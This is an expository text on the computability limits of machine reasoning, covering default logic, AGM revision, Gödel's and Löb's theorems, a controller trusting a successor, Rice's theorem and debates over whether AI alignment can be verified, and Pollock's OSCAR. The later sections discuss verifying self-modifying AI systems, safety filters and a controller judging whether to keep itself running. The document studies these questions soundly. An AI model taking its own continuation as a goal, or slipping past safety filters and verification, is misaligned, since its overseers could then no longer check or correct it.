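: ¬D / ¬D

The default lets the agent assume that the machine never stops (¬D) unless the axioms entail that it does (D). If the machine stops, the axioms entail D, which blocks the default. The only extension is then the set of the axioms' consequences, which includes D. If the machine runs forever, its run is an interpretation in which the axioms and ¬D are both true, so the default applies and the only extension contains ¬D.

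So the default applies to the altered two-state machine, which runs forever, but not to the original, which halts. The theory recommends the true belief in both cases, as it does for every other machine. But a program that could confirm every default conclusion could confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does. Since simulating a machine that halts will eventually show that it halts, combining the two methods would decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

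Default conclusions are therefore not semi-decidable, a result that goes back to Reiter's 1980 article. The University of Freiburg slides prove it using a theory with no facts and the single default : β / β, where β can be any sentence. The theory's only extension contains β exactly when β is consistent, so confirming default conclusions would mean confirming consistency. Because each of these theories has only one extension, the difficulty does not come from choosing between extensions.

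A program can't always confirm that something is *not* a default conclusion either. If a theory has no defaults, its only conclusions are the ordinary consequences of its facts, and no program can confirm every case in which a sentence does not follow from those facts.

Goldbach's conjecture is a more familiar case. Suppose the facts are the usual axioms of arithmetic and a default permits the agent to assume the conjecture. If there is a counterexample, the axioms entail that it is one, so the default is blocked. If there is none, the axioms and the conjecture are both true of the whole numbers, so they are consistent and the default applies. The default therefore applies if and only if the conjecture is true, and the agent would have to settle the conjecture to find out whether the theory supports believing it.

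Reiter also developed a proof theory for normal defaults. A default proof of a sentence is a finite sequence of defaults that meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the consequences of these defaults entail the sentence.
2. Each default's prerequisite follows from the facts and the consequences of earlier defaults in the sequence.
3. The facts and all the consequences are consistent.

If the facts are consistent, a sentence has a default proof exactly when it belongs to some extension. A program can confirm the first two conditions for a default proof by finding ordinary proofs, but no program can always confirm the third. The search for an ordinary proof can go on forever, but checking a finished one is mechanical, whereas checking a default proof can also go on forever.

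### How hard extensions are to compute

Logicians compare undecidable questions by asking what else a program would need to answer them. One standard for comparison is a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device, impossible to build, that correctly answers whether any program stops on a given input.

A type of question is *limit-computable* if a procedure can answer it by guessing and changing its guess finitely many times until it settles on the right answer, even if it never signals which guess is final. For example, a program can output "consistent" and switch to "inconsistent" if it finds a contradiction. The program changes its answer at most once, but an observer who sees "consistent" never learns whether that answer will last. *On Undecidability of Non-monotonic Logic* (Suchenek, 2006) attributes to Joseph Shoenfield and Stephen Kleene the theorem that the limit-computable questions are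 exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can decide.

Default theories with finitely many first-order facts and finitely many variable-free defaults are at this level. They have only finitely many combinations of defaults to try, and each can be checked by asking the oracle finitely many questions about entailment.

A default with a variable, such as "assume of any program x that it never stops", stands for infinitely many defaults. The questions can then be one level harder, so that a program with a halting oracle can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. Deciding them requires a stronger oracle, one that answers halting questions about programs that themselves use a halting oracle.

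This is the exact level for normal defaults. Marek, Nerode and Remmel (2006), in *Complexity of Recursive Normal Default Logic*, consider theories whose facts and defaults a program can recognise. They had already proved that every such normal theory has at least one extension whose members a program with a halting oracle can confirm. The program builds the extension in stages, each time applying the first applicable default and adding its consequence. Every member of the extension appears at some stage, but a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

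Their new result is that this bound cannot be lowered, because some normal theories have only one extension and deciding what it contains requires the stronger oracle. The following theory is a simplified version of their construction:

1. For each program x that stops on an input n, a fact records that it does so and after how many steps. A computer can check any such record by running x for that many steps.
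2. For each x and n, a normal default permits the assumption that x does not stop on n.
3. For each x and n, a further fact states that if x does not stop on n, then x is unreliable.

As in the halting example, the defaults correctly settle whether each program stops on each input. The ordinary facts then use these answers as a program would use an oracle. The only extension contains "x is unreliable" exactly when x fails to stop on at least one input, so deciding what the extension contains means deciding which programs stop on every input.

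Whether a program stops on every input is harder to determine than whether it stops on one, and neither a "yes" nor a "no" can always be confirmed. Both limits follow from the fact that no procedure can confirm, for every machine that runs forever, that it does. Given any machine m, suppose a program ignores its input and runs m. It stops on every input exactly when m stops, so a procedure that confirmed every "no" would also confirm every case of a machine running forever. Now suppose a program takes a number n, runs m for n steps, and then loops forever if m has stopped or stops if it hasn't. This program stops on every input exactly when m runs forever, so a procedure that confirmed every "yes" would do the same.

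The question is not limit-computable either. Suppose a procedure made an endless series of guesses about whether a given program stops on every input, and always settled on the right answer. We could use a standard technique to write a program r that has access to its own text. On input n, r skips the procedure's first n guesses about r and stops when a later guess is "no". If the guesses settle on "yes", there are only finitely many "no" guesses, so r runs forever on large enough inputs. If they settle on "no", r stops on every input. The guesses settle on the wrong answer in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

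So for some normal theories of this kind, even a system that never stops reconsidering its default conclusions will either keep changing its answer about some sentence forever or settle on the wrong one.

Choosing between conflicting defaults is a separate difficulty that remains even if every consistency test is easy. In *A theory of nonmonotonic rule systems II*, Marek, Nerode and Remmel study rule systems for which a program can list the finitely many essential ways to derive each conclusion. They use such rules to encode an infinite tree that branches left or right at each level. At each level, one rule concludes "left" unless "right" is in the set of conclusions, and another does the reverse. Further rules exclude paths that reach a dead end, so the extensions correspond exactly to the tree's infinite paths.

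Some trees of this kind have uncountably many infinite paths but no computable one, even though a program can check whether any given point is in the tree. An early turn may lead to a dead end so far away that no program can reliably detect it in advance. The corresponding rule systems have uncountably many extensions, none of them computable, though at least one is limit-computable. If a rule system of this kind has only finitely many extensions, all of them are computable. Marek and colleagues show that these results also hold for default logic.

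In general, finding out whether a theory has any extension can be even harder. Marek and colleagues report that the corresponding question for finite logic programs with variables, which can be translated into default theories, is "Σ¹₁-complete". The question is whether an infinite set with a certain property exists, and no finite series of ever stronger halting oracles can answer all questions of this form.

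These limits don't apply to a finite default theory in propositional logic. Marek and Nerode give an algorithm that considers each default as applied and as not applied, tests the resulting sets, and outputs every extension. It may take a long time, but it always finishes because consistency and entailment are decidable in propositional logic.

### Revising a logically closed belief set

AGM belief revision has no defaults, but it depends on the same test. A system may add a report p without removing any existing beliefs only if its closed belief set K does not contain ¬p. If K consists of the consequences of finitely many first-order premises, no program can confirm that K lacks ¬p in every case where this is true.

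A program might seem able to avoid the test by producing the revised beliefs in some other way. It can't, given two more AGM rules that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The revised set K * p must contain p, and it must be consistent whenever p is consistent on its own. Suppose a program took any finite list of premises and a sentence p, and returned a finite list of sentences whose consequences were the revised beliefs. We could use it to decide whether a machine stops:

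1. Give the program the machine's five axioms as premises and ¬D, "the machine never stops", as the new report.
2. Search for proofs of all five axioms from the list that the program returns.
3. At the same time, simulate the machine.

If the machine never stops, its axioms do not entail D, so the report contradicts nothing. The system adds the report and keeps all five axioms, and the search in step 2 succeeds. If the machine stops, the simulation ends. The search cannot succeed, because the revised beliefs are consistent and contain ¬D, so they cannot include all five axioms, which entail D. One of the two processes therefore always ends and correctly shows whether the machine stops. No program can do this for every machine, so there is no such revision program. The argument does not depend on how the program chooses which beliefs to give up.

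Where the test is decidable, AGM operations may be computable, but not all of them are. In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) study a broad class of logics that includes linear temporal logic, which describes how things change over an endless series of moments, with sentences such as "the pump runs infinitely often". They assume that a program can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. Even so, whenever a belief set contains infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, some ways of removing beliefs satisfy every AGM rule but can't be carried out by any program.

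The proof relies on counting. The AGM rules leave open which beliefs to give up, and each ordering of a certain infinite set of beliefs gives a different way of choosing. There are uncountably many orderings but only countably many programs, so no program can carry out some of these ways of choosing.

This matters less to someone designing a system, who needs only one good method. Klumpp and Ribeiro construct computable methods for linear temporal logic. They represent the system's beliefs with a finite automaton that accepts the sequences of events the system considers possible. To remove a belief, they add the most plausible sequences in which it is false. For revision, they say only that uncomputability is "likely" in these logics. The halting argument, by contrast, shows that no program can perform AGM revision for all finite sets of first-order premises.

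### Which answers an agent can confirm

The table lists the questions an agent may ask about its beliefs and procedures. The premises are finite sets of first-order sentences, and "p is still possible" means p is consistent with them. The last column shows whether some procedure always settles on the right answer after finitely many revisions.

| Question | Can a program confirm every yes? | Can a program confirm every no? | Limit-computable? |
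|---|---|---|---|
| Does p follow from my premises? | Yes, by finding a proof | No | Yes |
| Are my premises consistent? | No | Yes, by deriving a contradiction | Yes |
| Is p still possible? | No | Yes, by proving "not p" | Yes |
| Is p a default conclusion? | No | No | Yes for finitely many defaults without variables, but not in general |
| Does my procedure stop on every input? | No | No | No |

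## What a system can establish about its own reasoning

A system that checks its beliefs relies on its own reasoning, which it may also check. Three theorems limit what it can establish. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns proofs of a system's own consistency, Löb's theorem concerns the step from "I can prove p" to p, and Rice's theorem concerns general tests of what programs do. Writers on AI often conflate these theorems, but they apply under different conditions, and a way to avoid one may not avoid the others.

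### Proving one's own consistency

Sentences and proofs are finite texts, so we can encode each as a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, and a system with enough arithmetic can reason about its own proofs. Let T be such a system, for example Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers). We write □p for the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves p. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) therefore expresses T's consistency.

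Gödel's second theorem states that T does not prove this sentence if three conditions hold:

- A program can recognise T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic for elementary reasoning about its own proofs.
- T is consistent.

The proof starts from G, the sentence Gödel constructed for his first theorem. G is true exactly when T does not prove it. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because T can verify a finished proof. But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it would prove ¬□G as well and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that the second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside T. T therefore proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T does not.

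The reference article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that this result is about provability within a particular system. Another system may prove that T is consistent, as standard set theory does for Peano arithmetic. The theorem also does not apply to a program that checks whether four database entries about a pump conflict, because the program is not proving the consistency of its own axioms.

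A system's proof of its own consistency would provide little reassurance anyway. An inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent, so anyone who doubted T would have no reason to believe T's proof. The more serious loss is that T cannot use its own consistency as a premise in further reasoning.

The theorem is also hard to apply to reasoners that are not formal systems. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, points out that applying it to people means assuming that they reason only by formal rules and never make mistakes. A single contradiction makes the theorem inapplicable, because the formal rules derive every sentence from a contradiction. Charlesworth cites experiments on estimating magnitudes in which a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000%. Language models also contradict themselves, and their outputs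 do not come from a fixed list of axioms. The theorem therefore applies directly to a formal prover, or to an agent that acts only on formal proofs, but not to a language model as such.

### Löb's theorem

Consistency is a fairly weak guarantee, because a consistent system can still prove false sentences. A stronger guarantee would be that everything the system proves is true. To establish this for a particular sentence p, a system T must prove □p → p, or "if T proves p, then p". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T proves this implication only if it also proves p.

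The theorem needs three facts about provability in T:

- (a) If T proves p, then T proves □p.
- (b) T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- (c) T proves □p → □□p.

Fact (a) holds because T can verify any finished proof. Fact (b) holds because T can prove that a proof of p and a proof of "if p, then q" combine into a proof of q. Fact (c) holds because T can itself prove (a). For any p, Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences also gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then p".

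Suppose T proves □p → p. Then T proves each of the following:

1. □p → p, by assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p), by the construction of ψ.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)), from line 2 by (a).
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), from line 3 by (b).
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), from line 4 by (b).
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by (c).
7. □ψ → □p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □ψ → p, from lines 7 and 1.
9. ψ, from lines 8 and 2.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by (a).
11. p, from lines 8 and 10.

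If p is the sentence 0 = 1, then □p → p is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves 0 = 1, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, shows how little T can establish. By the eleven lines above, a system that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't prove even "if I ever prove Goldbach's conjecture, it is true" without giving us a proof of the conjecture itself.

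A system can use its own proofs despite Löb's theorem. Once it has derived p, it can use p without further justification. The problem arises only with proofs that are not available to the system. Suppose an agent's memory contains the note "I proved p last week", but the agent has deleted the proof. If the note is correct, T proves p, and adding p does no harm. But T does not prove that inferring sentences from such notes is safe in general. Either the designer has to build in a rule that allows these inferences, or the agent has to keep its proofs and recheck them.

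We could also add □p → p as a new axiom for every p, where □ still refers to provability in the original T. This gives a stronger system that proves T's consistency but not its own. If we instead made □ refer to provability in the enlarged system, Löb's theorem would apply to every p, so the system would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

### Introspection

A system may also check what it believes. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished *explicit* beliefs, which a system actively holds, from *implicit* beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Implicit beliefs are much like the commitments in Levi's account. In Levesque's logic, a system can explicitly believe p and "if p, then q" without explicitly believing q.

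If a system's explicit beliefs are the sentences it stores, it can easily check whether a sentence is among them by looking it up. Its implicit beliefs are the sentences that the stored ones imply. A proof search can confirm that a sentence is an implicit belief, but by Church's theorem no program can in general list all the sentences that the stored ones don't imply.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system T that reasons about all its own axioms at once cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system implies every sentence, so proving that T fails to imply even one sentence would prove T's consistency. T therefore cannot prove, for any sentence, that the sentence doesn't follow from its axioms. An agent with these axioms cannot even prove "my axioms do not imply that 0 = 1".

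The agent can establish that some of its beliefs do not imply a given sentence, as long as it uses stronger axioms than those beliefs contain. For example, Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and it proves the consistency of any finite selection of them, though not of all of them together. It also proves that the five axioms for the two-state machine that runs forever do not entail D, the sentence stating that the machine stops, because it can describe the machine's endless run. For its beliefs as a whole, the agent can report only that it has found no proof so far.

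### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also causes trouble when an agent has to judge another agent that reasons in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013. Suppose a controller opens a valve only after proving in T that doing so is safe. It is now considering whether to hand over to a faster controller that follows the same rule and also uses T. To approve the handover by its own standard, it has to prove that whatever the new controller does will be safe. The argument looks simple:

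1. The new controller will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action that the new controller takes will be safe.

The old controller can establish line 1 by reading the new controller's code. Line 2 is □p → p, where p is "this action is safe", and T proves this implication only for actions it already proves safe. The old controller would therefore have to prove every action safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of a faster successor. It faces the same problem in deciding whether to keep itself running tomorrow.

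One solution is for each controller to use a stronger system than its successor. T₁ consists of T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves p, then p" for every p. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. A controller using T₃ can then prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but the last controller can't approve any successor by this method. Each handover gives up some axioms, so a sequence of controllers that starts with T₃ has at most three handovers.

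Starting with a stronger system allows a longer line of successors, but not an endless one. *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995) describes a mathematician who starts with Peano arithmetic and repeatedly adds the Gödel sentence of the theory he has reached. He then combines all these theories into an "Omega theory" and continues from there. We can combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on in the same way, and an agent that uses the combined system can approve a successor that uses any of the numbered systems. But it has to pick one, and after that only a finite number of handovers is possible.

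The mathematician cannot complete the process by formalizing all his reasoning, including the step of trusting each new theory. McCullough explains that the resulting theory would prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences, can trust their own later judgements in a weaker sense.

### Weaker arithmetic and weaker consistency proofs

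Gödel's second theorem does not apply to systems with too little arithmetic. Dan Willard used this to construct *self-verifying* theories, which are consistent and prove their own consistency. Their basic operations are subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. They can express that one number is the product of two others, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's construction of a self-referring sentence fails without that proof. The theories can still include a great deal of mathematics, because we can add any true statement that some checkable property holds of every number, such as Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true.

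A theory that proves its own consistency in this way has two drawbacks. First, an agent using it could not assume that any two numbers have a product, which ordinary reasoning about long computations does all the time. Second, the theory's consistency statement is one of its axioms, so the proof is a single line. The reason to believe that axiom is an argument in ordinary arithmetic that adding it does not lead to a contradiction, so anyone who relies on the theory's proof of its own consistency still depends on a stronger system.

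Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency if we accept a different account of what a consistency proof is. Logicians usually express consistency as a single statement that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Artemov instead treats it as a series of statements, each that a particular derivation does not end in a contradiction. He gives a method that turns any derivation into a proof, in Peano arithmetic, of the corresponding statement. The method finds the most complex formula in the derivation, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and proves that every line of the derivation is true. Peano arithmetic also proves that the method always works. This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since the single statement about all derivations remains unprovable in Peano arithmetic.

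Any one of these statements is trivial, because we can check whether the last line of the derivation is 0 = 1. The important guarantee is the one that covers all derivations. Peano arithmetic can prove that, for every derivation, there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that it does not end in a contradiction. To conclude that no derivation does, one has to infer truth from provability in Peano arithmetic, and Löb's theorem prevents Peano arithmetic from making that inference here.

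A system can prove, for each of its derivations, that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, and still prove that the system is inconsistent. Let U be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, U is consistent. For each derivation in U, U proves that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, because this takes only a finite check. U also proves that there is a proof for every case, because it proves that it is inconsistent and that an inconsistent system proves everything. Yet nobody would accept this as U's proof of its own consistency. Artemov's method is more informative because it shows that the lines of a derivation are true, but an agent choosing a successor would still need the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

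### A system that its users trust

People who trust a system can sometimes answer a question about it that the system itself cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this into a theorem about AI. They consider a system A that receives a problem and either answers it or outputs "don't know", and they define three properties:

- A is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, which is what "sound" means for a checker. If A uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
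- A group of people *trusts* A if they all assume that A is accurate. They may rely on a proof or on tests, and they may be mistaken.
- A is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that no system has all three properties. Its main example is deciding whether a program stops on every input. In the simplest case, the system, A, is deterministic and always finishes. A program g, similar to q from the halting proof, runs A on g's own text, loops forever if A outputs that g always stops, and otherwise stops. Either definite answer would be wrong, so an accurate A outputs "don't know". The sound halting checker ran forever, which kept q from stopping, but A finishes, so g stops on every input.

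In this simple case, nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run g and watch it stop. Trust becomes important in the general version, which does not assume that A always finishes or that it gives the same answer every time. Instead of running A, the program g₂ takes as input another program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. It then does the following:

1. Check whether the record is a possible run of A on P that ends with the answer "P always stops". If not, output 0 and stop.
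2. Otherwise, run P on the same input, put the word "Not" in front of P's output, and stop.

Step 1 always finishes because the record is finite. If A is accurate, step 2 also finishes, because g₂ reaches that step only when A has concluded that P always stops. So if A is accurate, g₂ stops on every input.

But if A output this about g₂, there would be a record of the run in which it did. Given its own text and that record, g₂ would reach step 2 and run itself on the same input, which would repeat forever, so A's answer would be wrong. An accurate A can therefore never give the right answer about g₂, but anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that answer in a few lines.

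Panigrahy and Sharan derive similar results for planning, where the task is to find moves that lead to a goal or to prove that there are none. A program's steps can be treated as moves, with stopping as the goal. They also have a version with a time limit. Suppose a program asks A whether it will stop within N steps, stops if A answers no, and otherwise runs forever. If A answered no well before the limit, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore abstain or take almost N steps, even if N is a trillion, yet someone who trusts A can show in a few lines that the program does not stop within the limit. This version doesn't depend on unlimited running time, so it also applies to real, finite computers.

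Allowing A to be uncertain does not avoid the problem either. Suppose A always finishes, and whenever it has some chance of outputting "stops" or "does not stop", that chance is within 0.25 of the actual probability that the program does so. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that A still always abstains on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

### Who may assume that the system is accurate

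One might object that the human in this theorem starts with an advantage. The proof about g₂ depends mainly on the premise "A is accurate", which the theorem gives to the human but not to A.

A could derive "if A is accurate, then g₂ always stops" as easily as a human could. But if A assumed its own accuracy and output "g₂ always stops", it would be wrong about g₂, and the assumption would be false. A human can safely assume that A is accurate because the human's conclusion is not one of A's outputs. For the same reason, a second AI system, B, that assumes A is accurate can get the right answer about g₂, although it will fail on the corresponding program built from B.

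The meaning of the result also depends on why people trust A. If they have only tested it, their proof about g₂ relies on an unproved premise, and it is questionable whether their solution is "provably correct". If they have proved A's accuracy in Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic also proves that g₂ always stops. A never outputs this, so the gap that the theorem identifies is between A and the axioms people used to verify it.

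In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no program can match human mathematical reasoning. If he knew that a formal system F captured everything he could establish, he would also have to regard F as sound. He would then conclude that F's Gödel sentence is true, although F does not prove it. McCullough replied that human reasoning may instead be computable but unsound, or that people may be unable to know both what their reasoning powers are and that those powers are sound.

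In one thought experiment, an experimenter asks a subject, "Will you push the 'no' button?", and the subject may answer only by pushing "yes" or "no". Either answer would be wrong. A truthful subject pushes neither button and knows that the correct answer is "no", but he cannot give it. In a second version, probes replace the buttons. They read the subject's beliefs and turn on a "yes" or "no" light accordingly. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes that it won't, it flashes, and he is wrong. If he reasons from the assumption that his own beliefs are sound, he will conclude that the light won't flash and make this mistake.

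An onlooker who assumes the subject's beliefs are sound can correctly predict that the "no" light will stay off. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, the human corresponds to this onlooker and A to the subject with the probes. McCullough concludes that the limitation does not come from a lack of intelligence, since thinking harder would not help the subject solve the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan likewise do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they note that A may still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

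### Rice's theorem

An outside observer with stronger axioms, or with justified trust in a system, can overcome the limits that Gödel's and Löb's theorems place on that system. But Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits outside observers too.

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a forbidden command" is both semantic and non-trivial, but "has at most 100 instructions" is not semantic because it depends on the program's text. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

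The proof is a reduction from halting. Programs that run forever on every input either have the property or lack it. Suppose they lack it (if they have it, we use the opposite property instead), and choose a program s that has it. To find out whether a machine m stops on an input w, write a new program that does the following on any input y:

1. Run m on w and ignore the result.
2. Run s on y and give its output.

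If m stops on w, the new program gives the same outputs as s, so it has the property. If m runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A general test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof of Rice's theorem does not involve axioms, consistency or a system's trust in itself. Unlike with Gödel's theorem, moving to stronger axioms doesn't remove the limit. But Rice's theorem rules out only a test that works for every program, and it allows proofs about individual programs, including the one running the test.

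### Does Rice's theorem make alignment unverifiable?

An AI system is *aligned* if it does what people intend. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of sufficiently general AI systems without errors, gaps or impractical running times. He concedes that an exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed finite system, though it may take far too long. But he objects that a general system may modify itself, and a certificate for one version may not cover later versions.

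Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no test works for arbitrary AI systems but recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. One of their designs takes a model that always halts and adds a filter, which replaces any output that fails a fixed test with one known to pass. A short proof shows that every output of the combined system passes the test, however complicated the model is. Rice's theorem allows this because the proof covers only systems with this design, not every program.

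The guarantee depends on how good the test is, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining a suitable test is the main difficulty. The guarantee also applies only to the outputs that the filter checks. A language model may finish each response but run forever as part of an agent that keeps calling it, so Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's total number of steps.

In the preprint version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues go further and claim that ensuring that a system halts also makes its alignment decidable. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, as in their example of inputs with a fixed number of bits, but not in general. A program could, for instance, receive a number n, run a machine m for n steps, and output a forbidden command if m has halted by then or "OK" otherwise. This program always halts,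 but it outputs a forbidden command on some input if and only if m eventually halts.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system does not cover all the finite systems it might turn into, and that by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can certify all universal claims about finite systems. But a particular universal claim may still be provable. For example, Melo and colleagues mention a function that clips a network's output to a number between 0 and 1. This proves that the output stays in that range for networks of every size, without checking each size separately.

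His result about self-modification has a similar limit. He considers rules that turn each program into its next version and make at least one safe program unsafe. Applying Rice's theorem again, he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether such a rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. He infers that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

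A small example shows that this inference fails. Call a program safe if it always stops and outputs an even number. Suppose the modification rule turns each program into a new one that first runs the old program on input 0. If the output is 0, the new program runs forever. Otherwise, it runs the old program on the input it was given and adds 2 to the output. A program can carry out this rule, and the rule also meets Gumbau Mezquita's other conditions. It makes the program that always outputs 0 unsafe, and programs that never output anything remain unsafe. But starting from the program that always outputs 2, the rule produces programs that always output 4, 6, 8 and so on. A one-line induction proves that every version is safe, even though each behaves differently from the one before.

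Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently general AI systems will inevitably be misaligned. Undecidability alone does not imply this. Even if no algorithm can identify every aligned system, many may exist, including some that people can prove to be aligned. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

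Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes results of this type as worst-case, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He still considers general guarantees infeasible for systems in open-ended use, partly because people would have to specify in advance what counts as acceptable behaviour. Rice's theorem does not address that difficulty, since it assumes the property to be tested has already been defined.

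## Accepting conclusions provisionally

An agent often has to act before it can establish that nothing it knows counts against its beliefs, and in first-order logic it may never establish this. In *OSCAR*, a paper on the reasoning program of that name, the philosopher John Pollock argues that such an agent has to accept conclusions first and then keep looking for reasons against them.

### Reasons and defeaters

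Pollock starts from how little any agent knows. Someone who wants to adopt a kitten knows nothing about almost all the kittens in the world, but can still choose one. Even checking a wristwatch against a clock tower requires assuming that the tower clock still shows about the same time after the observer looks away, which logic does not guarantee. An agent therefore needs inferences whose conclusions are usually true but may be false. The premise of such an inference is a *prima facie reason*. For example, an object looking red is a prima facie reason to believe it is red.

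A *defeater* is Pollock's term for an argument against a conclusion or against the inference that led to it. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If a reliable colleague says that the object is not red, her statement rebuts the conclusion that it is. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt only the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. If the agent learns that red lamps are shining on the object, it should stop inferring the object's colour from its appearance, because almost anything pale looks red in that light. But the lamps give the agent no reason to believe that the object isn't red.

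When two arguments rebut each other, the agent compares their strengths and accepts the stronger one, or neither if they are equally strong. An undercutting defeater removes the agent's support for the conclusion without supporting the opposite. In the Cleopatra example, "the book is a novel" is an undercutting defeater.

Only inferences from prima facie reasons can have defeaters. An agent that doubts the conclusion of a deductive proof has to give up one of the premises.

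### Why the agent cannot rule out defeat first

A cautious designer might want the agent to check for defeaters before it draws each conclusion. Pollock's argument against this design has five steps:

1. By Church's theorem, no procedure can decide, for all premises and conclusions in first-order logic, whether an argument from the premises to the conclusion exists.
2. A defeater is itself the conclusion of an argument.
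3. Therefore no procedure can decide, for every inference, whether the agent's premises support a defeater for it.
4. An agent that waited to rule out defeaters before each inference would sometimes wait forever.
5. The agent therefore has to draw conclusions without having ruled out defeaters, and assess them afterwards.

The third step needs slightly more argument than the first two, because an agent's defeaters might all be sentences of some simple, decidable kind. The default about halting shows that defeaters in first-order logic need not be so simple. The default presumes that a machine never stops, and a proof that it does stop rebuts that presumption. No procedure can always determine whether such a proof exists.

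According to Pollock, many programs for this kind of reasoning do check for defeat while they build arguments, which forces them to use decidable logics such as propositional logic. He considers these logics too weak for a generally intelligent agent because its knowledge could include any part of science and mathematics, as he writes in a shorter paper with the same main title, *OSCAR* (Pollock 2007).

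### How OSCAR works

OSCAR runs a loop with two operations. It draws a conclusion, and then it recomputes which of its conclusions are defeated. The first operation adds to an *inference graph*, a record of all the premises and conclusions so far, with links that show which statements support or defeat which others. The second operation labels everything in the graph as defeated or undefeated. In simple cases, four rules determine the labels:

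- Premises and perceptual inputs are undefeated.
- Any other conclusion is undefeated if at least one undefeated argument supports it.
- An argument is undefeated if every inference in it is undefeated.
- An inference is defeated if an undefeated argument supports a defeater for it, and otherwise it is undefeated.

The graph is finite at every stage, so there are only finitely many ways to label it. The second operation therefore always ends, but the search for further arguments may go on forever.

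We can extend Pollock's red-light example to show the loop at work. Suppose a warehouse agent's store contains three entries from the start. A camera record states that a crate in bay 4 looked red at 3 p.m. A lighting schedule lists red lamps for bay 4 at that hour. A notice states that the schedule was not in force that day. The agent reasons from one entry at a time:

1. **Accepted.** From the camera record, the agent infers that the crate is red. The graph contains no defeater, so it accepts the conclusion.
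2. **Withdrawn.** From the schedule, the agent infers that red lamps were shining on the crate. This undercuts the inference from the crate's appearance to its colour, so the agent no longer accepts that the crate is red.
3. **Restored.** From the notice, the agent infers that the schedule is no guide to which lamps were on. This undercuts the inference that red lamps were shining on the crate. The original inference no longer has an undefeated defeater, and the agent again accepts that the crate is red.

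OSCAR also continues to reason from defeated conclusions. In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of OSCAR's manual, Pollock explains why using an example of two long arguments, in which the last step of each defeats an early step of the other. Suppose a program completes one argument, marks the early step of the other as defeated, and stops working on that other argument. It will never reach that argument's last step, so it won't find that the argument it accepted has a defeater too. OSCAR therefore flags a conclusion as defeated but keeps drawing inferences from it, possibly at a lower priority.

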